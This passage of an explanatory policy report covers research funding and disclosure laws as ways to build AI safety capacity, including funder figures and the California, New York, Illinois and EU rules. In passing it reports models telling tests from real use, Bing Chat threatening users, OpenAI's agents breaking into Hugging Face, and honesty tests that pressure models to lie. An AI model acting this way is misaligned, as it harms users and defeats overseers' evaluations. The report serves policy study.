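# Research funding and transparency duties as ways to build capacity for AI safety policy

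## The case for building capacity before specific defences

Research funding and disclosure duties can be introduced before governments know which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) will prove serious. Governments or private donors pay researchers to study the risks. Disclosure laws require the developers of certain AI systems to tell the public, or a public body, what they know about those systems. Neither measure stops a harmful system by itself, but supporters expect both to build the skills, tools and institutions that later defences and laws will need. Such policies are therefore called capacity building.

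The case for research funding and transparency duties starts from a problem of timing. A government that regulates early, on thin evidence, may entrench a rule that does not work, but if it waits for proof, it may act after the damage is done. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". David Collingridge described a related problem in 1980, that a technology is easiest to steer while nobody yet knows its effects and hard to change once they are clear.

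Rules that identify AI models by the computing power used to train them show how an early rule can become outdated. Developers have since found that they can improve results by using more computing power while a model is answering, so a training threshold may miss some of the models it was meant to cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger of waiting with the early internet, which was designed for a small and trusted community. A 1976 article already listed 339 computer-related crimes from a single year, with an average loss of $544,000, and warned that the operating systems of the day were very hard to secure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines on the network. It copied itself beyond his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The authorities prosecuted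 Morris but did not change the network's design, and the weaknesses persisted as the network became commercial. Because the warnings came true in this case, it does not show how often early warnings deserve action.

Two of the causes that Bengio and colleagues give for the dilemma explain why research funding and disclosure duties so often appear together. The first is that researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a given output or detect its dangerous capabilities before release, a gap that research funding addresses. The second is that developers know things outsiders do not, such as what data they used, what safety problems arose in development and how a model did in internal tests. Disclosure duties address this imbalance.

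### Capacity and high-stakes systems

Technical capacity means the trained people, methods, tools and data needed to measure AI risks and reduce them. Institutional capacity means the staff, legal powers, budget and procedures that let a public body obtain, understand and act on information about AI. A country can have one without the other. For example, a university laboratory may have an excellent test that no official has heard of, or a ministry may have the power to demand technical documents but no staff with the expertise to understand them.

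*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) uses facial recognition to illustrate an early version of the capacity argument. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's Gender Shades project tested commercial systems and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The project built on a dataset and a method developed earlier by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States' measurement agency. IBM updated its system in response. The next year NIST published its own evaluation of more than a hundred systems, with some 1,200 pages of technical analysis, and reported significant demographic disparities. Public spending on measurement had helped outside researchers, and NIST had the staff to study the same question on a far larger scale.

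Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do much of this work in-house. Officials who measure AI systems themselves gain skills that other departments can borrow, can reuse the same infrastructure for new questions, and depend less on third parties. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not build such infrastructure, companies would fund measurement schemes to suit their commercial interests, and new deployments would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

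The term "high-stakes AI system" can mean a very capable general model whose failure or misuse could do serious harm, or a system that makes consequential decisions about people, such as who is likely to commit a crime or which child is at risk of abuse. Bommasani and colleagues concentrate on the first kind, and use "frontier models" for the most capable of the large general-purpose models on which other companies build applications. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses about 50 uses of the second kind. Most rely on decades-old statistical methods, usually simple regression. A more complex example, the health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor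 had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

The two senses call for different laws. A law that applies only above a threshold of computing power would not cover a regression model used to help decide prison sentences. The useful knowledge is also found in different places. Much of what matters about a frontier model is in its developer's test results, while the flaw in the sepsis tool became apparent on hospital wards.

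### Prerequisites and "no-regret" policies

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and they oppose drastic measures premised on an uncontrollable superintelligence. Their case for building capacity rests more on uncertainty than on that forecast. A forecaster needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model of the process, as in poker, to give an event a grounded probability. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither for catastrophic AI risk, so estimates depend on personal judgement and differ by orders of magnitude. Each possible policy's effects are also uncertain in both direction and size, and people with different values would weigh the same outcomes differently.

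They conclude from this that a policy should be acceptable to people with a wide range of values, and that it should remain helpful, or at least harmless, if its assumptions turn out to be wrong. Requiring a licence to build AI models does poorly on the first requirement, because the state would be limiting freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject, whereas funding research on defences restricts nobody. They also treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, and would judge any AI policy partly by the evidence it yields.

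Narayanan and Kapoor's general approach to catastrophic risks is resilience, a term they take from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who define it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Marchant and Stevens compare it with three other ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution both require regulators to identify dangers before deployment, which is difficult with AI. Liability applies after the harm, when the cause may be hard to establish, and the threat of liability can deter useful development. Resilience means acting beforehand to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the proposals for resilience into four groups.

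| Group | Examples | When it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Broad societal resilience | Protecting the free press and equitable labour markets | Whatever the future of AI |
| Prerequisites for technical defences and policymaking | Research on AI risks; transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems; technical expertise in government; international cooperation; AI literacy | Whatever the future of AI |
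| Direct interventions | Early warning systems; defences against identified risks; legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers; reporting of adverse events | Whatever the future of AI |
| Measures suited to AI as a normal technology | Competition, including open model releases; wide availability of AI for defence; several regulators in place of one | If AI remains a normal technology; they might make a superintelligent AI harder to control |

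Research funding and transparency requirements count as prerequisites because, on this account, they make the direct interventions possible. An early warning system is of little use until somebody knows which signs to watch for and has the data to detect them. The two groups overlap somewhat, since a duty to report adverse events is classed as a direct intervention but is also a disclosure duty.

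Narayanan and Kapoor call all their policies "no regret" except the measures suited to normal technology. They mean that the policies will help whichever view of AI's future proves right, and they say the prerequisites in particular will build capacity even if their own view is mistaken. This is a claim about robustness to different forecasts, and it doesn't establish what the policies cost, how much they help or whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. The other measures also depend on capacity, because Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course, and a government can change course in time only if it can tell where AI is heading.

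### The same proposals from other starting points

If the no-regret claim is right, people with quite different expectations of AI should want the same measures, and some do. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor looked for agreement with three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. Those three gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. All five still wanted developers to be transparent about their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate the systems, and governments to have the expertise to follow the industry. They also agreed that rapid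 gains in capability made in secret would be dangerous, though they disagree about how likely such gains are. Agreement among five writers is some evidence that the proposals do not depend on one forecast, but it does not show that the proposals work.

The California report began after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024 and asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do. The resulting working group recommended "evidence-generating" policy: public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harm after release. It did not endorse any particular law. Bommasani and colleagues sum up the approach as "trust but verify". Companies know most about their own models, so the state should draw on their expertise, have them publish what they find and arrange for someone independent to check it. They want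 independent checks partly because tobacco manufacturers had research that confirmed the harm of smoking but paid for public statements that stressed doubt. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treat SB 53, California's 2025 disclosure law, as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by producing evidence for later policies.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise people who want strong evidence before regulation, among whom they include Narayanan and Kapoor. Apart from that dispute, they add to the case for capacity by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to assess, document or report. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and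 a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation.

Thin evidence, they argue, can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, because a mistaken ban may do considerable harm. But it is a reason to go ahead with a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. A mistake in a process rule also does less harm. If a government asks developers to register every model above some level of computing power and sets the level badly, a few companies fill in unnecessary forms.

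Casper and colleagues list fifteen process measures, from government institutes that study AI risks to the reporting of incidents. Nine of them require developers to document things such as their risk assessments, their security measures and how they would shut a system down. As of February 2025, they gave the European Union full credit for nine of the fifteen measures and the United Kingdom full credit for one. They expect documentation to change conduct as well as inform officials. Lawyers currently advise companies to avoid putting dangers in writing because an opponent could use the document in court. If every developer had to keep such records, and courts could compare one company's with another's, careful records would protect the companies that kept them.

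Some object that these measures would burden developers. Proponents reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding practices on the list. This argument is weaker for smaller companies. Others fear that disclosure would lead to substantive rules. Proponents accept that it might, but only if the information persuades legislators that such rules are needed, and they see no reason to keep that information from a democracy.

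### The claim as a chain of five links

These writers all argue that money or a legal duty produces knowledge, that a body able to use this knowledge then develops a defence or makes a policy decision, and that this reduces harm. Each step depends on conditions that may not hold.

Research funding has to go to important questions that would otherwise go unanswered. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety researchers concentrate on what models could do and have learned strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers actually use them. A legal duty to disclose has to apply to the developers who hold the important information, and it has to cover the right parts of that information. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark thought governments could learn what they needed from published research and products on the market, and they expressly did not ask for privileged access to company secrets.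 Bengio and colleagues report that by 2026 leading companies had internal systems more capable than anything they sold. Governments cannot find out what those systems do by testing public products.

Research and disclosures must produce knowledge that policymakers can use. Research has to yield measurements that track the real danger, which has become harder as models more often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Disclosures have to be accurate, complete and prompt, and companies have reason to fall short of this when the news is bad. Casper and colleagues recount that after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company patched the faults but never published a report on their causes.

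Somebody must be able to use the knowledge. A public body needs staff who understand it, the legal power to ask further questions, and procedures quick enough to keep up with AI. AI capabilities improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. Courts, newspapers, research groups and rival developers may also use the knowledge, and each needs different information in a different form.

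The knowledge then has to change what somebody does, because even good knowledge is no use to an official who would have made the same decision without it. A technical defence needs one organisation to build it and others to install it. Since the benefits of resilience spread widely, each has a reason to let someone else pay.

Finally, the defence or decision has to reduce harm. A defence must work against real attackers and accidents, and must not help attackers more than defenders. A tool that finds software flaws, for example, helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them. A law must address the actual cause of the harm, and companies must obey it. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence so far on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks.

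Because each link depends on the one before it, modest weaknesses multiply. If each of five links holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold only about a third of the time. These odds are only an illustration, and the real process has shortcuts and loops that a simple chain leaves out. For example, IBM changed its facial recognition software after two researchers published their results, without a public body acting as an intermediary. An agency with capable staff can also choose better research to fund, so institutional capacity adds to technical capacity as well as drawing on it.

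## Who funds AI risk research and what the money produces

Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for research on AI risks, but nobody has a reliable total for the field. Some funders announce commitments that span several years, while others report what they paid out in a single year. Several also support the same organisations, so adding their figures counts some money twice.

### Philanthropy, governments and companies

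The largest known funder of AI risk research is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training researchers and supporting the institutions they need). It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

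These commitments exceed what researchers spend in a year because they can cover several years. A $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, covers three years, and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, covers two. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) lists Redwood's grant as $36 million, about half of Coefficient Giving's figure, so the lower number may be one year's share.

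Other philanthropic funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $50 million in 2025, though this includes work on other catastrophic risks. Its running total for AI risk rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, allocated about $34 million to 89 organisations in 2025. Roughly $29 million of that went to AI, an estimate midway between the $28.2 million for organisations working mainly on AI and the $30.6 million if every organisation with some AI work is counted in full. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, began a $10 million programme on the science of AI safety.

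Funders of AI risk research overlap in the organizations they support. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the main backers of FAR.AI, a non-profit research laboratory in Berkeley. They include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a fund that the AI industry supports through its safety association, the Frontier Model Forum.

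Government grants for AI safety are small compared with Coefficient Giving's. The best documented government programme is the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. The project funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, some of it private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences. Canada takes part through its own AI safety institute and the research organisation CIFAR, and Australia through its institute. *Strengthening AI Resilience*, also from the UK institute, describes an earlier British programme that made 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total.

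In the United States, the National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on safe machine learning in 2023 and 2024, and a quarter of that came from Open Philanthropy. In 2025, the European Commission's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety. These figures probably understate what governments contribute, because ordinary science budgets also pay for work on reliable software or robust machine learning. The total depends on how much of that work is counted as AI safety research. For 2023, one set of assumptions puts the academic contribution at $220,000, and a looser set puts it at $64 million.

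AI companies do not publish comparable figures for their own safety research. Their spending can be roughly estimated by multiplying a guessed number of safety researchers by twice the median salary, to allow for overheads. For 2023 this gives about $32 million across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. The companies are now much larger, and the method probably misses much of what they spend on computing, so the estimate is a poor guide to their spending in 2026.

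Their giving to outsiders is better known, but not all of it concerns AI risk. When Zaremba described its plans in *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". The programme covers the safety of AI models, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and defences against engineered pandemics. The foundation also gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, but none of that was for risk research. OpenAI itself offered $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in computing credits to 14 research and pilot projects. One of them will use AI to study how well South Korea's parliament oversees the government, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026).

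### What each kind of award pays for

A project grant pays a team to answer a particular question. The researchers propose the work, the funder has it reviewed, and most of the money goes to salaries and equipment for a fixed period. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) describes a typical grant of $412,500 over two years for work on safer AI systems. Such a grant produces papers, perhaps some software, and students who know the subject, but the team may break up when the grant ends.

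General support funds an organisation as a whole and lets its managers choose the research questions. FAR.AI planned to use its funding to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, add a team working on technical questions of governance, and train over 20 fellows annually. An organisation of this kind can respond to problems that nobody foresaw when the funder made the grant. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood, which already had the staff for the work, as one of two outside investigators.

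Funders also create organisations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation around it. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist of the AI Security Institute when the Alignment Project began. Philanthropy can therefore add to technical capacity while competing with governments for the people that institutional capacity depends on.

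In a call for proposals, the funder chooses a subject and invites anyone qualified to apply. The Alignment Project, for example, opened in July 2025 and drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants worked with the institute on their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final choice. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 winners, fewer than 8% of applicants. The 60 projects share £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each.

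AI can change a lot in seven months, and some private funders promise faster decisions. Astralis Foundation says it will make final decisions within eight weeks for *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, its $10 million call for work on what countries other than the US and China can do. But a slower process can draw researchers from further outside the field. The Alignment Project's winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information affect behaviour and will apply their methods to the control of AI systems.

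Some of the money pays for fellowships, which train people. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes that recruit outside the usual channels of universities and AI companies, and generally train people in groups with a mentor or a set curriculum. Most do not require a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning. Many open applications only briefly, once or twice a year, so extra money may take months to produce more trainees.

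Some funders provide computing credits for experiments. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training AI models, for safety research on models that anyone can download. The Alignment Project included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT. Credits help teams that can already pay salaries but lack computing power. They cost the provider less than their face value, and they limit the research to what the provider's system can do.

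A prize pays only for success, so the funder doesn't have to guess who will succeed. But entrants must find the money to do the work first, which favours established organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI companies inspect each other. With a contract, the buyer specifies what it wants and pays a supplier to deliver it, as the European Commission did with its AI safety tender. A contract is the surest way for a public body to get a test it can use at once, but the least likely to turn up something the buyer had not thought of.

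Funders rarely know what would have happened without an award, whatever its form. After each grant, Longview Philanthropy asks whether it made the world better, how it compared with expectations and whether Longview would make it again. The answers depend on the judgement of the people who chose the grant.

### What economists have measured

Researchers who win grants usually publish more than those who don't, but this may only be because reviewers pick the better researchers. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of the money by finding cases in which something close to luck decided who got it. The best evidence comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder.

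Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied applications for the NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000, comparing similar scientists on either side of the funding cut-off. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They attribute this small effect to scientists who narrowly missed a grant continuing their research with money from elsewhere. The result means only that one funder's decision about an established scientist often matters less than it appears to; research money may still achieve a lot in total.

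For AI risk research, the effect depends on what rejected applicants do next. Few funders work in the field, so a rejected university group has fewer alternatives than a medical laboratory has. But a machine learning researcher can easily find a job at an AI company. The research might continue there, but the company would decide what to publish. The same two economists also studied NIH fellowships for scientists who had recently finished their doctorates. A fellowship again produced about one extra publication over five years, but for people at that stage this was a proportionally larger increase, of 20%. This gives some support to funding newcomers.

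In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) estimated how NIH funding for whole areas of research affects patenting by private companies. Each NIH review panel covers a branch of science, and the agency ranks applications within their panel. Its institutes, which are responsible for different diseases, then fund applications in order of rank until their budgets run out. An application can therefore miss out because its panel happened to contain strong competitors, and some combinations of disease and science receive more money than others of equal promise. Azoulay and colleagues used these chance differences in funding, and traced grants to papers and papers to the patents that built on them. An extra $10 million led to two to three more patents by private companies. About half of the effect appeared in diseases other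 than the one for which the NIH had paid.

That is good evidence that public research can reach industry, often by a route nobody planned, but it applies only partly to AI. A drug company that uses NIH research can patent the result and sell it, so it has a strong reason to follow the literature. An AI company that adopts a better test for dangerous behaviour may delay its own product and gain nothing in return. Unplanned uses are also less welcome in AI, because a method developed for safety may make models more powerful.

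Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, asked how much it costs to get scientists to change subject. He compared the topics of targeted NIH funding calls with the earlier work of the scientists who could have applied. Scientists mostly applied to calls close to their existing work, and even a small change of direction took substantial extra money. He also found that targeted grants may repay this cost, because they attracted more productive scientists.

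This result matters for calls for proposals in AI safety, many of which aim to attract researchers from other fields. The Alignment Project's 800 applications suggest that many researchers are willing to switch, although some applicants may have redescribed existing projects. Some people may also give up less by switching now than they would have before. Astral Codex Ten recommends safety research to mathematicians who wonder what they will do as AI takes over their current work.

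### What $10 million buys

Coefficient Giving recently approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will bring mathematicians into AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. According to Astral Codex Ten, he hopes to hire 10–30 mathematicians by January 2027 and have 30–100 by September. The institute hasn't published its costs, so the following calculation rests on assumptions.

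Suppose 20 people start in January 2027 on salaries of $200,000, and offices, support staff, benefits and computing double the annual cost to $400,000 each. The grant then pays for 25 researcher-years, which funds the group for 15 months, until the end of March 2028. If a mathematician new to AI needs six months to learn the subject and nine more to produce a publishable result, the first results would appear just as the money ran out.

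| Full cost of one researcher for a year | Researcher-years from $10 million | How long 20 people can work | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 50 | 30 months | End of June 2029 |
| $400,000 | 25 | 15 months | End of March 2028 |
| $800,000 | 12.5 | 7.5 months | Mid-August 2027 |

The institute might face the highest cost if it had to come close to matching AI companies' salaries. The grant would then pay for six months of learning and six weeks of research. If costs instead stay at $400,000 but the institute expands to 65 people in September 2027, the money will run out by early November. An initial grant of this size therefore makes sense mainly as a commitment to pay more later.

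At the rate Jacob and Lefgren found for NIH grants, the same $10 million would produce about six additional papers. The figure for Tsimerman's institute could well be higher, because it adds mathematicians to AI safety research who would otherwise have stayed in pure mathematics, while an established medical scientist with other sources of money could do much the same research without an NIH grant. Neither calculation shows whether the papers would make any AI system safer.

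### Whether the field can absorb more money

If trained people are scarce, extra money may only raise their pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that much of an increase in US research spending went into higher wages, because the number of scientists cannot rise quickly. He estimated that studies that ignore this may overstate the effect of research funding by 30–50%.

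Coefficient Giving says that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries. Higher salaries add researchers to the field when they attract people from outside it, such as from an AI company's product team, but not when they move researchers between safety organisations. In *The Flood*, Leicht sees a related shortage in political work on AI safety, where only a handful of organisations in Washington could use a large amount of new money.

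The number of applicants suggests the opposite. The Alignment Project turned down more than 700 proposals. Mowshowitz, who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on three rounds of grants, recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but that by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could fully support. Both accounts can be true if many people are ready to carry out research but few have the experience to lead it. In that case, fellowships would do little good without mentors, who take years to train.

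Funders are short of people too. Coefficient Giving says its staff's time is the main limit on what it can achieve. It has responded by shortening its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved the $10 million for Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him. Mowshowitz worked well beyond his required hours and still could not look seriously into every promising application. Quick decisions may be right if powerful AI is only a few years away, but they make it more likely that money goes to people the grantmakers already know.

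A sudden increase in funding can also do damage if it doesn't last. The US Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then let it stagnate. Universities had hired and built in response to the growth, and the share of applications funded fell from about 30% to about 20% within a few years. AI safety organisations that double in size on a two-year grant take a similar risk.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

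Some critics argue that much of what is called safety research mainly helps companies build better products. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model using people's preferences among its answers. Safety researchers helped develop the method to teach AI systems what people want, and it then helped turn language models into commercially successful chatbots. FAR.AI still cites it as a measure of success and hopes its own work will be as transformative.

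In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues tested part of this criticism. For each of dozens of language models, they combined results on standard ability tests into a single score for general capability, then checked how closely the model's safety test results followed that score. The match was close on many safety tests, including a well-known test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer could therefore improve its safety results by building a larger model, and present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Other safety tests did not show this pattern, and more capable models did worse on one that measures knowledge useful for making weapons.

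These correlations show that some tests are poor measures of safety, but showing that safety research speeds up AI would require evidence about what companies did with the findings. Later work has produced better tests. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and colleagues separated honesty from accuracy by first finding out what a model believes and then pressuring it to say something else. They found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

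When choosing projects, a funder can ask whether the work would make a model safer at the same level of ability. Thinking Machines Lab invites research on a similar question, whether training can make a model better at defending computer systems while improving its skill at attacking them as little as possible.

The line between safety and capabilities research is hard to draw in practice. One of the Alignment Project's grants went to physicists at Stanford University who want to make the results of AI training more predictable, so that developers can steer models towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the models' design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, companies will have a commercial reason to adopt the method, which would spread its safety benefits but also give companies a cheaper way to build powerful models. Since companies already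 spend far more on capabilities than anyone spends on safety research, a single grant is unlikely to change the pace of capabilities progress much. The stronger worry is that scarce safety money pays for work that the companies would have done anyway.

### Who chooses the questions

In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed roughly twelve times as much to AI safety as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI. When one funder is that large, its mistakes affect the whole field, and researchers have reason to propose what they think it wants. Longview Philanthropy tells wealthy donors that their money can be several times more valuable if it goes to projects that the largest funders will not fully support. Longview has an interest in saying so, because it also invites them to give to a fund it runs, but one would expect such gaps. Small donors do little to fill them. Longview is closing a fund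 that was open to everyone, which had granted more than $3.5 million since 2022, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. That total is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026.

Much of the expected new money depends on the success of the companies whose products the researchers study. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has projected that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. In October 2026, before Anthropic went public, Chen asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) what would happen to safety funding if the companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that established donors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn also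 have a lot invested in AI. One of the people he consulted replied that safety funding might matter less after a crash, presumably because progress in AI would have slowed. But somebody would still have to study the systems already in use.

The clearest evidence on whether industry money affects research results comes from medicine. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies that compared drug and device trials by who had paid for them. Trials funded by a manufacturer were 27% more likely to report that the product worked. The sponsor often helped design those trials of its own product, whereas OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project passes through a government body with its own reviewers. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company's assurance that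 the money does not influence the selection. The first round supports this, since OpenAI described a process that was already under way, with many proposals reviewed. Influence over later rounds would be harder to see, because applicants might simply avoid subjects that could embarrass a sponsor.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers neglect how people actually misuse AI, which is partly a complaint about who sets the agenda. British grants are consistent with this criticism. The AI Security Institute's programme on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other systems that use AI cost at most £4 million, compared with £27 million for alignment. Alignment is a legitimate subject, and its backers would answer that waiting for real cases is a poor way to prepare for systems that could escape human control. Some money is also going to research on everyday use, as with the OpenAI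 Foundation's plan to study how AI affects young people.

Lack of funding is only one reason for the gap. Researchers can test whether a model will write a convincing fraudulent message, but only its developer can see which accounts asked for such messages, and only banks and the police are likely to know whether anyone lost money. A larger grant would not give researchers access to those records.

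## What developers must disclose, to whom and when

A disclosure duty can require companies to release records that no research grant would make available. How much they release depends on which companies the law covers, what event triggers the duty, what they must disclose, to whom, how soon, and what happens if they don't comply. Laws in California, New York and Illinois treat these six points in much the same way for the most capable general models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same core template. The European Union's rules cover more companies and require them to give most of the information to a regulator.

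*California SB 53* (2025), the oldest state law, has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies most of the detail, including the deadlines below. Following the Code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act either way.

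| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same, if the model has a link to New York | Same thresholds as California | All providers of general-purpose models; more duties if the model poses "systemic risk" |
| What triggers the duty | Being a large developer; a release; internal use; an incident | Same | Same | A release; a change in risk; an incident |
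| What must be said | Framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries, incident reports | Same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Same as New York, plus an audit report | Framework, Model Report, incident reports, technical documentation |
| Who receives it | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Public; the state's emergency management agency; Attorney General | AI Office; companies that build on the model; public, in summary |
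| Deadline for an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty for main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Which companies have to report

The state laws classify developers by computing power and then by revenue. A frontier model is a general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer.

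Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also publish a framework and tell the state about risks from models they use internally. The main penalty clause in each state applies only to large developers, so smaller ones do not face the main fines if they breach their duties.

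The version of New York's law that first reached the governor would have prohibited the release of a model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations, according to the think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The amended law has no such prohibition. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a large developer by basing it on revenue instead of computing, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The remaining rules govern process, but one has a substantive effect. In all three states, a large developer must comply with its own framework, which makes its promises there enforceable and gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

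The laws cover few companies so far. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that only a handful of models exceed the threshold. It cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws also apply to developers based elsewhere if people in these states can use their models.

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to document it. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

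### What the public can read

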